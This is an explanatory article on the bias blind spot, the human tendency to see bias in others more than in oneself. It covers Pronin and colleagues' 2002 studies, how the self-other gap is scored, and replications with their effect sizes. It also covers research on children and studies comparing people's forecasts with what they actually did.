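# The bias blind spot: why people see bias in others more than in themselves

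## What the bias blind spot is and where the idea came from

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less subject to bias than other people. Pronin, Lin and Ross, psychologists at Stanford University, named the effect in 2002 in *The Bias Blind Spot*, drawing on their own surveys and experiments. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reviews later research that has found the effect in children, across cultures, and in settings where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medicine, investing and law.

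Drug company sales representatives, for example, give doctors gifts. A doctor may accept that these gifts sway doctors in general, and may notice the effect in a colleague, while remaining sure that his own judgement is unaffected. Pronin (2006) reports this pattern among physicians in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, a review article printed in 2007. Neither belief is absurd, since gifts do influence people and some doctors may well resist them. A problem arises when most doctors believe that they are among those who resist.

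### Biases and cognitive illusions

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from an accepted standard, such as accuracy, logic or impartiality. Random errors tend to cancel out over many judgements, whereas a bias pushes the same way each time. For example, people guess that their work will take less time than it does (the planning fallacy). Once they know how an event turned out, they think that outcome was more likely all along (hindsight bias). An irrelevant number they have just seen pulls their next numerical estimate towards it (anchoring). Much of the research on such errors grew out of a programme that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started in the early 1970s, as the chapter *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* describes.

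That chapter's title borrows from the study of vision. The standard comparison is with a drawing that Franz Müller-Lyer published in 1889. Two horizontal lines have the same length, but the fins at the ends of one fold back over the line, while those of the other splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, even after a ruler shows that it is not. Psychologists call an error of judgement a cognitive illusion when it can persist in the same way after the person has learned about it. The speaker in Washington State University's recorded lecture *Naive realism the bias blind spot* (2019) had studied one such error for about ten years, but realised a couple of hours before the talk that they had made it in a conversation that day. Pronin and colleagues admit something similar about the planning fallacy. They kept promising to finish manuscripts early, even after years of finishing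 them late.

The bias blind spot distorts a person's estimate of how much anchoring, self-interest or party loyalty affects their own judgement compared with other people's. It is a bias about biases, unlike anchoring, which distorts estimates of quantities in the world. One reason to call it an error is that a group cannot be less biased than its own average, although any one member may be. The error therefore shows up in the answers of many people taken together and seldom in one person's answer.

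The same arithmetic applies to the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most members of a group to rate themselves above its average on desirable traits. The science writer Michael Shermer cites a College Entrance Examination Board survey of 829,000 high school seniors in which fewer than 1 percent rated themselves below average at getting along with others, and 60 percent put themselves in the top tenth. Pronin and colleagues accept that the blind spot can be seen as another instance of this effect, with freedom from bias as the desirable trait. They also point out that the better-than-average effect has limits, since people tend to rate themselves below average at telling jokes and programming computers, where incompetence is hard to miss.

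One of their 2002 experiments tested whether people who show the better-than-average effect would admit to it. They asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including dependability, objectivity and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read a description of the effect, which said that 70 to 80 percent of people show it, and were asked how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 conceded that they had rated themselves too generously. The rest said their ratings were accurate or too modest. The experimenters assumed that no more than about half of the 91 could really be better than average. If so, at least 33 of the 79 had wrongly placed themselves above average, and at least 14 of those denied having inflated their ratings.

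The comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines fails here, in a way that makes the blind spot look worse. Someone who has measured the lines still sees a difference but no longer believes in it, whereas most of these students read about the illusion and went on believing it. But the students had no objective measure to check themselves against. Nobody can easily measure a student's considerateness against everyone else's, and the same is true of most judgements in which people suspect bias.

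### Where the idea came from

The 2002 paper builds on two older ideas. One is that people have poor access to the causes of their own judgements. The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed earlier experiments and reported several small new ones. In the best known of the new experiments, the researchers posed as consumer surveyors in a shop and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everybody denied that it had affected their choice.

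In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, looks and mannerisms, which were essentially the same in both versions. When asked, they insisted that these features had lowered their opinion of him, though the effect ran the other way.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own choices, they mostly report a theory about what would plausibly cause such a choice, not something they observed in their minds. Their evidence was that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. Such explanations can be correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one, but they fail when the real cause is something nobody would think of, such as where a pair of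 stockings lay on a table.

The stocking study alone is weak evidence. Nisbett and Wilson granted that shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, judged Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier work selective. They also argued that the new data did not hold up against an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter wants to hear. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical objection that sceptics about introspection confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. On this view, introspection is about the process, so a shopper's ignorance of the causes does not show that introspection is untrustworthy.

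That may defend introspection in general, but it does little to show that the doctor can tell whether the gifts biased his judgement. Bias is a question of what caused his decision. If introspection tells him only how the decision felt as he made it, a clear conscience is poor evidence that the gifts had no effect.

The other idea is naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it is, so that reasonable people with the same facts will agree. Lee Ross and Andrew Ward developed it in the mid-1990s, and *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) traces a version of it back to Gustav Ichheiser in 1949. People who believe their own view simply follows from the facts have to explain disagreement by something about the other people, and bias is a ready explanation.

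Before 2002, researchers had mostly asked about people's awareness of bias one bias at a time, often as a side question in a study of something else. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross single out one exception, David Armor's 1999 dissertation on what he called the illusion of objectivity. Armor had people rate themselves against their peers on a single scale, and on average they rated their own judgements as more objective. The 2002 paper extended the question to a list of well-known biases. In its first surveys, people rated themselves and others separately, and students rated themselves as less susceptible than the "average American" to all eight biases in the first list.

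### The argument of Pronin's review

Pronin, by then at Princeton, drew on several dozen studies in her review and sorted the biases into four categories. The first is self-enhancement, which includes the better-than-average effect and the habit of claiming credit for success. Married people overestimate how much their spouses will claim credit for settling quarrels and deny blame for breaking things around the house. The second is self-interest. College students' own plans to give blood did not depend on whether they would be paid, but they assumed payment would influence their peers. The third is group loyalty. Party affiliation can lead people to back policies that go against their own values, and they recognise this influence in others but deny it in themselves. The fourth is errors of prediction and estimation, such as anchoring, which people recognise more readily in others than in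 themselves.

The evidence for a blind spot is stronger for some of these biases than for others. To show one, a study has to ask people about both themselves and others, but for the planning fallacy and hindsight bias, Pronin cites only work showing that people miss the tendency in themselves. The planning fallacy's place on the list is especially doubtful, because in the 2002 surveys by Pronin and colleagues, people rated themselves and others about equally prone to it. The researchers had predicted this because a missed deadline is obvious afterwards.

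Pronin traces the blind spot to three sources: people's trust in their own introspection, naive realism, and the wish to think well of themselves. One harm she names is that errors go uncorrected, because people who assume they would notice a bias see no need to guard against it. That would explain why experiments that merely warn participants about a bias have had limited success. The inference is reasonable, but researchers had not yet tested it, and Pronin listed as an open question whether people who come to admit their biases then do anything to correct them.

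The other harm is escalating conflict. Each side concludes that the other is biased, acts more aggressively as a result, and so gives the other more reason to think the same. In one series of experiments, researchers led some participants to see suicide terrorists as biased in their decisions and others to see them as objective. The first group favoured bombs and ground strikes, and the second favoured negotiation and diplomacy. These experiments tested only whether seeing bias leads people to want force, and they used opinions about a distant enemy. Pronin argued that two parties can provoke each other in a full spiral, based partly on work from her own laboratory that was still unpublished.

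### Are such biases really errors?

A sceptic can object that none of this matters if the so-called biases are sensible ways of thinking. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had argued this since the early 1990s, when he attacked the research programme that Kahneman and Tversky had founded (Gigerenzer, 1991). *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* sets out his three reasons for doubting that some of the biases the programme had identified were errors. First, for statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency, a question about the probability of a single event has no correct answer. Second, statistical rules ignore what a problem is about, and can clash with the conversational conventions people use to interpret a question. Third, statistical norms conflict with each other, so a researcher who marks an answer wrong has already chosen one norm over another. On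 this reading, Gigerenzer does not deny that correct answers exist, but objects that researchers took their existence and nature for granted.

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) argued in response that Gigerenzer had misrepresented them and ignored critical evidence. Their main empirical point was that people also make large, systematic errors when judging frequencies, where his objection to single-event probabilities does not apply. Gigerenzer (1996) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, that they had misstated his claims. He also complained that researchers were diagnosing cognitive illusions by "unnecessarily narrow norms of sound reasoning". In 2004, Joachim Krueger and David Funder called for a more balanced social psychology, one less focused on finding problems in how people think. Gigerenzer (2018)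 still objected that economists treated departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the human mind when the flaw might lie in the theory.

Pronin cites Gigerenzer as well as Krueger and Funder, but does not take a side. The studies in her review mostly treat bias as an influence that makes judgement depart from an objective standard or break an accepted rule, and sometimes as one the person would not want. But she writes that she is concerned less with the nature of bias than with people's perceptions of "what they themselves would characterize as bias". Pronin, Gilovich and Ross had taken the same position two years earlier.

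This works well enough for the blind spot itself. The doctor already regards the influence of gifts on his colleagues as a bias, so one can ask why he exempts himself without first settling what rationality requires. It works less well for the claim that the blind spot leaves errors uncorrected, because that claim holds only if the biases are errors. If relying on an anchor usually serves people well outside the laboratory, failing to notice it does them little harm. But Gigerenzer's three reasons concern statistical reasoning, and they hardly apply to gifts to doctors or a voter's party loyalty, where the standard is impartiality and the people concerned already accept it.

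## How the gap between self and others is measured

Researchers measure the blind spot with a questionnaire. Each item describes one bias in a few sentences, and people rate how much they show it and how much an average other person does. Pronin and colleagues, for example, described the self-serving bias as a tendency to take credit for success at school or work while blaming failure on things like poor teaching. They used the more neutral words "effect" and "tendency" instead of "bias". They asked participants, "To what extent do you believe that you show this effect or tendency?", and then asked the same question about the average American. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("strongly"), with 5 labeled "somewhat".

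The self-other gap for one bias is the rating of the average other minus the rating of oneself. A person's blind spot score is the mean of these gaps over all the biases in the questionnaire. With k biases, and with O and S standing for the ratings of others and of self:

score = [(O₁ − S₁) + (O₂ − S₂) + … + (Oₖ − Sₖ)] / k

Suppose that an invented respondent, Anna, answers three items on a scale from 1 to 7:

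| Bias | Average other | Anna | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging attractive people too favourably | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Taking credit for success but not for failure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Judging a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Anna's score is (3 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1. A score above zero counts as a blind spot, and a score below zero means the person sees themselves as more biased than others. The score does not show that Anna puts herself above the middle of the scale on two items, or that she thinks she is worse than average on one of them.

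Some researchers instead ask people a single question about how susceptible they are compared with the average person. Pronin and colleagues did this in an airport survey designed mainly to test whether the blind spot is self-flattery. This method is quicker, but it yields only one number, so researchers can't tell whether someone who answers "slightly less" thinks well of themselves or poorly of other people.

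### The first surveys

In the first of the 2002 surveys, 24 Stanford students filled in the questionnaire as homework for a psychology course on conflict and misunderstanding, before the class had discussed any of the biases. The list had eight:

- taking credit for success but not for failure (the self-serving bias)
- liking an option more after choosing it
- judging attractive people too favourably (the halo effect)
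- accepting evidence that fits one's views and finding fault with the rest
- thinking less of a proposal because the other side in a negotiation made it
- seeing news coverage as slanted against one's own side
- blaming victims for their misfortunes
- letting self-interest colour one's view of the common good

The students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American, a gap of 1.44 points. The gap was statistically significant for all eight biases, meaning chance alone would seldom produce gaps that large. Thirteen students rated themselves first and eleven rated the average American first, and the order made no difference.

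Students at a prestigious university might be right that they reason better than most Americans, so Pronin and colleagues also gave the survey to 30 students in the following year's class and asked them to compare themselves with their average classmate. The gap shrank to 0.80 points (5.05 for self, 5.85 for classmates) and was significant for only four biases: the self-serving bias, victim-blaming, the halo effect and the tendency to devalue an opponent's proposal. With 30 people, a modest gap on a single item can easily miss significance, so the result does not show that the other four gaps were zero. Pronin and colleagues also included three personal shortcomings, such as procrastination, to test whether people exempt themselves from every kind of failing.

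The gap shrank because ratings of others fell from 6.75 to 5.85. The students' self-ratings were also slightly lower than those of the year before, which on its own would have widened the gap. One likely reason for the lower ratings of others is the new comparison group. Another is that the first survey described what "people" do, while the second described what "some people" do, a change Pronin and colleagues made to remove any pressure to rate one's peers as highly susceptible. Because both things changed at once, comparing the two surveys cannot show how much each contributed.

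The 24 students in the first survey also rated one of their parents. They rated the parent as less biased than the average American on every item and about as biased as themselves, except that they thought themselves more prone to the halo effect. Pronin and colleagues attributed this similarity to reluctance to claim superiority over a family member. The students saw far more bias in an abstract average person than in someone they knew, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the comparison group.

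### A scale for comparing individuals

The 2002 surveys were designed to show a gap in a group, but testing whether some people have a larger blind spot than others requires a questionnaire that ranks individuals consistently. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues set out to make one. They assembled 27 items, some copied from the 2002 surveys, and gave them to 172 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated themselves and the average American from 1 to 7.

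The researchers then dropped items that described the same bias as another item in a different setting, and items whose gaps correlated with the rest of the scale at less than 0.40. This left fourteen items, including stereotyping, favouring one's own race, avoiding bad news, and failing to help in an emergency because other people are present. People rated the average American as more biased than themselves on all fourteen. The largest gap, 2.13 points, was for doing or believing something because many others do. The smallest, 0.83, was for judging evidence that an activity is dangerous more harshly when one does the activity oneself.

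Answers to the different items were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (this measure approaches 1 when answers to different items rise and fall together). Eight days later, 83 of the participants took the 14-item version, and their two scores correlated at 0.80. So a person who claims a large advantage over others on one bias tends to claim one on the rest, and still does a week later. Selecting items that correlate with one another helps rank people, but it does not produce a representative sample of human biases, so the average gap over these fourteen need not hold for biases in general.

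Scopelliti and colleagues next gave the scale to 661 new participants. The mean score was 1.48 out of a possible 6, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a person's score from the mean) of 0.95. Men and women scored about the same, age made no difference, and people with more education had somewhat smaller gaps.

This sample is the source of the widely repeated figure that more than 85 percent of people rate themselves as less biased than the average American. The researchers tested whether each participant's fourteen gaps were reliably above zero, using a lenient threshold, and 85.2 percent of participants passed. The share of people with any score above zero must therefore have been at least as high. One person had a score significantly below zero, which *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2015) reported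 as only one of the 661 having "said they were more biased than the average person". Nobody asked participants that question directly, and the test would not have identified a person whose average fell just below zero.

### How large the gap is

To compare studies that used different scales, researchers convert the gap into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When each person rates both self and others, researchers can divide the mean gap by the standard deviation of people's gaps. Calculated this way, Scopelliti and colleagues' effect size is 1.48 / 0.95, or about 1.56, which is very large.

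The original surveys were small, so Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the second one with more people in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021). They preregistered the study, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. The 969 participants were 45 students at the University of Hong Kong and two groups of American online workers, of 303 and 621 people. All three groups rated themselves as less biased than others, with d values of 0.68, 0.93 and 1.29. The pooled estimate was 1.00 (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33).

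The team also repeated the 2002 experiment in which students read about the better-than-average effect and then judged their self-ratings. In the largest group, 109 of 621 people (18 percent) said they had rated themselves too generously.

A year later, *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reported much smaller gaps. In the first experiment, 653 Canadians and Americans each rated seven of Scopelliti and colleagues' fourteen items. In the second, 404 people rated six biases, four of them errors of reasoning or estimation, such as anchoring. Both experiments showed a gap for every bias, but the overall d values were only 0.45 and 0.40.

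Part of the difference arises because the two studies calculated d differently. Dividing the t statistics from Mandel and colleagues by the square root of the number of participants gives the version that Chandrashekar and colleagues used, and raises the values to 0.54 and 0.44. The table uses that version throughout.

| Study | People | Compared with | Scale | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
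| Pronin and colleagues, Survey 1 | 24 US students | average American | 1–9 | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| Pronin and colleagues, Survey 2 | 30 US students | average classmate | 1–9 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | 661 US online workers | average American | 1–7 | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 45 Hong Kong students | average student at their university | 1–9 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 303 US online workers | others | 1–9 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
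| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 621 US online workers | average American | 1–9 | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| Mandel and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 653 Canadians and Americans | average survey respondent | 1–7 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Mandel and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 404 Canadians and Americans | average survey respondent | 1–7 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The gap appears in every study, but the largest d is almost four times the smallest. The best single explanation for this variation seems to be whom participants compared themselves with. The d was above 1.2 in every study where they rated the average American, and below 0.9 where they rated classmates, fellow students or fellow respondents. This could also explain, without reference to culture, why the gap was smaller for the Hong Kong students than for the American workers. The Hong Kong students rated fellow students, and their result is close to that of the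 Stanford students who rated classmates.

The two most closely matched studies are Scopelliti and colleagues' first sample and Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, which used the same items and scale. Averaged over the fourteen items, Scopelliti and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers rated the average American 5.40 and themselves 3.97, while Mandel and colleagues' participants rated the average respondent 4.73 and themselves 4.20. The gap was 0.90 points smaller in Mandel and colleagues' experiment, and about three quarters of the difference came from lower ratings of other people.

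Mandel and colleagues also did other things differently: they recruited through a commercial survey panel, included Canadians, and excluded 111 people from the first experiment for failing an attention check. Among these studies, only the parent ratings in the first 2002 survey changed the comparison person and nothing else, and those ratings came from 24 students.

The choice of biases seems to make only a modest difference to the gap. In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, the gap was 0.59 points for the two social biases and 0.43 for the four cognitive ones. But gaps for single biases are unstable. The d for the halo effect was 0.12 in their first experiment and 0.37 in the second, and Scopelliti and colleagues had found a gap of 1.73 points for it, among the largest on their scale. A ranking of biases by how blind people are to them would probably change with a different sample.

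Little of the gap seems to come from people exaggerating the contrast when the two questions sit side by side. In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues put the questions about self and others in separate blocks, with unrelated tasks in between, and randomised which block came first. The order had no effect, and the gap was nearly as large as in the first experiment. They attribute the gap to the descriptions, in which people read that the bias is common before being asked how common it is.

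### The gap in children

Adults reliably show the gap, and *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* (Elashi and Mills, 2015) examines when it starts. The study tested children aged 7 to 10 with short stories about biased behaviour, such as picking a best friend as the winner of a contest when someone else did better. Other stories described neutral behaviour, such as liking to get presents when it is not one's birthday. The children circled "a lot", "a little" or "not at all" behind a cardboard screen so that the experimenter could not see their answers.

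In the first experiment, the children rated how much they were like the people in the story, and how much a child called Paige or Paul was. They rated themselves as less like the biased characters than Paige or Paul was, by 0.23 points on a three-point scale, but showed no such gap for the neutral stories. In the second experiment, they rated how much they, or "a regular kid", did these things. The gap grew to 0.63 for biased behaviour and was 0.20 for neutral behaviour. As with adults, the gap was wider for an average person than for a named one, although the wording of the question had also changed.

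The two experiments found different changes with age. In the first, 9- and 10-year-olds admitted less bias in themselves than 7- and 8-year-olds did, while both groups rated Paige or Paul about the same. In the second, the two groups rated themselves similarly, but the older children saw more bias in a regular kid (2.33 against 2.04). Both differences only just reached significance, and the groups had 20 to 26 children each.

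Hagá, Olson and Garcia-Marques (2018) included younger children in *The Bias Blind Spot Across Childhood* and found results that favour the second pattern. In one study, they told 60 American children that most kids their age say they run faster than others simply because people usually think they are better than other people. Each child then guessed how another child had answered and rated their own speed again while imagining a race that the experimenter would watch. Ratings ran from −2 (much slower than others) to +2 (much faster).

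The five-year-olds rated themselves at 1.25, so as a group they overrated their speed, but they guessed that the other child had answered 0.00, which meant no exaggeration. The eleven-year-olds rated themselves at 0.25 and expected the other child to claim 1.05. Only 2 of the 20 five-year-olds expected the other child's answer to be more flattering than their own, compared with 5 of 20 eight-year-olds and 12 of 20 eleven-year-olds.

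A second study, with 79 Portuguese children and a wider set of biases, gave a similar result up to the age of nine. A blind spot appeared in 8 of 28 five-year-olds, 18 of 26 nine-year-olds and 13 of 25 twelve-year-olds. At every age, most children denied that they themselves would be biased. Among the five-year-olds, 64 percent thought another child would be unbiased too, while 62 percent of the nine-year-olds expected the other child to be biased. Hagá and colleagues conclude that small children believe everyone is objective, and that the blind spot appears when they stop believing this of other people but still believe it of themselves.

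That account fits the data better than the idea that children grow more conceited with age, but the samples are small, and different children took part at each age, so nobody tracked the gap in the same child over time. The eleven-year-olds' results are also hard to interpret, because they hardly overrated their running and so had little bias to be blind to.

The running study also shows that a small gap does not guarantee good judgement. The five-year-olds had no blind spot by this measure, but they were wrong about both themselves and their peers. They had first rated their own speed at 1.15 on average, so their guess of 0.00 for another child was far too charitable. The eleven-year-olds had first rated themselves at 0.35, so their guess of 1.05 was too harsh.

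### What the score can show

The argument for calling the gap an error is that a group cannot, on average, be less biased than its average member. If every member accurately rates both their own bias and the average member's, the two sets of ratings have the same mean. If the means differ, at least one member has misjudged their own bias or the average member's.

The most important of the argument's three conditions is that the "average other" must be the average of the people giving the ratings. Studies that compare Stanford students with the average American do not meet this condition. Strictly, neither do studies that compare Mechanical Turk workers with the average American, because the workers are not a random sample of Americans. Studies that use the average classmate or the average survey respondent do meet it. The designs that fit the argument best have produced the smaller gaps,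 and the most striking figures, including the 85 percent, come from designs that fit it less well.

The subtraction is also valid only if people use the scale the same way for themselves and for others. If "somewhat" means one thing when Anna rates her own conduct and another when she rates that of strangers, her two ratings are in different units.

The last condition is that people take "average" to mean the arithmetic mean. Many will picture a typical person instead. In a group of ten where nine people deserve a 6 and one deserves a 1, the mean is 5.5 but the typical member is a 6. If everyone rated themselves and the typical member correctly, the group would still show a gap of 0.5 points. An uneven spread like this could explain part of a small gap, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a gap of 1.48 points.

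Even when all three conditions hold, the gap shows only that the group contains an error, not who made it. In an invented group, Ben, Carla and Dev deserve ratings of 2, 4 and 6, so the group's average is 4. All three correctly rate the average member at 4. Ben and Carla also rate themselves correctly, but Dev gives himself a 4. The mean self-rating is therefore 3.33, and the gap is 0.67. Dev made the only mistake, yet his individual gap is 0, the same as Carla's. Ben, whose ratings were both correct, appears to have the largest blind spot, with a gap of 2.

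Scopelliti and colleagues' figure does not prove that 85 percent of people are mistaken about themselves. Some of them really are less biased than average, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish them from the rest.

The score also doesn't show which of the two ratings is wrong. Suppose Ben, Carla and Dev all rate themselves correctly, at 2, 4 and 6, but Ben and Carla rate the average member at 5 while Dev says 4. The gap is again 0.67, this time because Ben and Carla think the group is more biased than it is. The difference is the same in this case and the previous one, which is why Mandel and colleagues recommend analysing the two ratings separately as well as the difference. In their two experiments, people with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger gaps, and the correlation was the same size both times. In the first experiment this was because they rated themselves lower, and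 in the second because they rated others higher.

Analyzing self-ratings and ratings of others separately shows which rating changes, but not which is accurate. To judge accuracy, researchers also need to measure how biased the people in the group actually are.

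## Which is wrong, the view of oneself or the view of others?

To find out whether people misjudge themselves or each other, researchers have to compare people's ratings with their actual behavior. Epley and Dunning (2000) raised the question about generosity in *Feeling "holier than thou"*. People usually expect to behave more kindly than their peers, which could mean that they are too cynical about their peers or too charitable about themselves. Pronin still listed the question as open in her review. She thought the blind spot sometimes comes mainly from people denying their own biases and sometimes mainly from overestimating other people's, and she asked what determines which.

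### Denying a bias just after showing it

One approach is to bring out a bias in people and then ask whether they showed it. Pronin and colleagues did this with the 91 Stanford students who compared themselves with the average Stanford student and then read about the better-than-average effect. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant the same as the average student, the students rated themselves 6.44 on average for the three good traits and 3.64 for the three bad ones.

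Of the 79 students who had placed themselves above average overall, 24 percent admitted inflating their ratings, 63 percent called the ratings accurate and 13 percent called them too modest.

The remaining 60 students denied inflating their ratings. Pronin and colleagues assumed that half of the class, or 46 students, really were better than average. At most 46 could then rightly claim to be, so they estimated that at least 14 of the 60 were wrong.

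The figure of 46 is generous to the students in two ways. It holds only if everyone who deserved an above-average rating claimed one, and some of the 12 students who made no such claim may have deserved it. It also includes any students who were above average but rated themselves too high. A student who deserved 5.5 and gave herself 8, for example, is not counted among the 14.

In another way, the figure may overstate the students' error, because a few very selfish students could raise the average selfishness enough to put most of the class below it. But for all 60 to have been right, about two thirds of the class would have to be better than average.

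Embarrassment probably doesn't explain the denials. The instructions said that the researchers wanted to know how accurate the ratings were, and the description presented the effect as something most people show, so the students had little reason to be embarrassed about admitting it. The main limitation is that nobody asked the students whether their classmates had inflated their ratings. The experiment therefore shows that people's views of themselves can be wrong and hard to change, but not whether their views of others are any more accurate.

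When Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment, 18 percent of all 621 American participants admitted bias, as did 9 of 43 students (21 percent) in a separate Hong Kong group. These figures are not directly comparable with the 24 percent from Stanford, which is a share only of those who had rated themselves above average. People who rated themselves as average or worse have no flattering claim to withdraw, so including them lowers the share who admit bias.

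The published figures allow a rough comparison on a common base. At Stanford, 87 percent of the students rated themselves above average. If the same share of the 621 Americans did so, and all 109 who admitted bias were among them, then 20 percent of the Americans who rated themselves above average admitted bias. Alternatively, the share of all 91 Stanford students who admitted bias would be between 21 and 34 percent, depending on the answers of the 12 who did not rate themselves above average. On either basis, a large majority did not admit bias.

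The different count matters more for the replication's statistical test, which compared the answers with an even split between admitting and denying bias. That benchmark makes sense if the below-average half of the group overrated itself and the other half did not. But some people probably rated themselves below average correctly and had no bias to admit. The Hong Kong students in particular rated themselves only mildly favorably, averaging 5.74 for good traits and 4.16 for bad ones. They were also taking a social psychology class and knew something about biases, yet they were no more willing than the Americans to say that they had shown one.

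### Judging oneself and a partner on the same test

In another experiment, Pronin and colleagues asked people about their own bias and someone else's in the same situation. They brought in 20 pairs of Stanford students who were strangers of the same sex. The students matched 18 photographs with 18 self-descriptions, in what the experimenter called a test of social intelligence. He then falsely told one randomly chosen student in each pair that they had got 14 out of 18, better than most Stanford students, and the other that they had got only 6. Each student then rated how valid the test was, from 1 to 7.

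In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid. In those pairs, the average rating was 4.53 among high scorers and 2.13 among low scorers, though leaving out the other five pairs makes the effect look somewhat larger than it was. Differences in real ability cannot explain the effect, because the scores were assigned at random.

The students next read that some people find a test more valid when they do well on it. The experimenter showed them both scores and both validity ratings, and asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's evaluation of the test. On a seven-point scale, the students in the 15 pairs rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. They also rated how far each evaluation reflected a "self-protective" tendency, giving their partner 4.07 and themselves 3.67, a difference that could easily be due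 to chance.

Nearly all of the gap came from the successful students. They rated the influence on their partner at 5.00 and on themselves at 3.67, while the students who had failed gave almost equal ratings of 3.60 and 3.40. The successful students may have been right to see more influence on their partners. Pronin and colleagues note that the students who failed were further from the middle of the validity scale than those who succeeded. If someone with no stake would have rated the test at 4, failure shifted ratings by almost two points and success by only half a point. But if that person would have rated it at 3, success had the larger influence. Everyone who took the test received a score, so we can't tell from the experiment which group was more biased.

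The study also lacked pairs in which both students had the same score, as Pronin and colleagues admit. Every student judged a partner with opposite interests, and in the 15 pairs the partner also disagreed about the test. The students may have seen bias in other people generally, or only in people who disagreed with them. A student who had failed might not have suspected bias in another failed student who called the test worthless.

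Cynthia McPherson Frantz (2006) examined a related case, in which people judge who is right in a conflict. According to Pronin, people tended to side with the person who shared their group identity and denied that this had swayed them. If group membership predicts which side people take, they are not all judging impartially, however fair they feel. The finding suggests that people misjudge their own bias, but it does not measure how well they would judge the same bias in others.

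### Forecasts of good behaviour

Forecasts of behavior are easier to check than ratings of bias, because researchers can wait and see what people do. Epley and Dunning asked students to predict how they and their peers would behave in situations involving kindness or civic duty. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports the results alongside later work from Dunning's laboratory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the situations below, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each gains by betraying, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

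| Behaviour | Forecast for self | Forecast for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up spilled puzzle pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping to pick them up, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

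In every case, people's forecasts were slightly too favorable for others and much too favorable for themselves. The gap between the two forecasts can therefore understate how wrong people are about themselves. In the daffodil study, students overestimated their own generosity by 40 points and their peers' by 13, so the gap was only 27 points.

Even if people are too optimistic about themselves, their forecasts might still be the best guide to who will act. Someone who says she will vote may be much more likely to do so than someone who says he won't. Dunning describes a test of this in one of the voting studies. People's forecasts of their own voting correlated with their behaviour at 0.51. Forecasts by strangers who had five pieces of information about the person did almost as well, at 0.48.

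The last two rows of the table, from a study by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning, are the closest to the blind spot because they measure an influence on helping as well as helping itself. Being in a group lowered people's helping by 27 points. Students expected it to lower other people's helping by 22 points and their own hardly at all, so they understood how the situation affects people but didn't apply it to themselves.

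In another study, researchers offered people a service that gave them savings tips and monitored their spending. People expected it to do almost nothing for them but to make others 17 percent more likely to meet their budget goals. It actually made the people assigned to it about 11 percent more likely to do so. People's view of others was too cynical, since it exaggerated how much others depend on outside help, but it was closer to the truth than their view of themselves.

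These studies are limited as evidence about the blind spot because most of them concern good conduct, which people have an obvious reason to predict of themselves, whereas many biases carry less moral weight. Much of the work also comes from one laboratory, and one of its studies found an exception. Children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later had the chance to give them. Those from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' giving accurately.

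### When the view of others is too cynical

Studies of self-interest give the opposite result. In the best-known study, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) asked students whether they would give blood for free or for 15 dollars, and how many of their peers would. According to the newsletter Experimental History, 63 percent said they would do it for free and 73 percent for the money, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students estimated that only 32 percent of their peers would do it for free, but 62 percent for the money. They expected payment to raise their peers' willingness by 30 points, but it raised their own stated willingness by 10.

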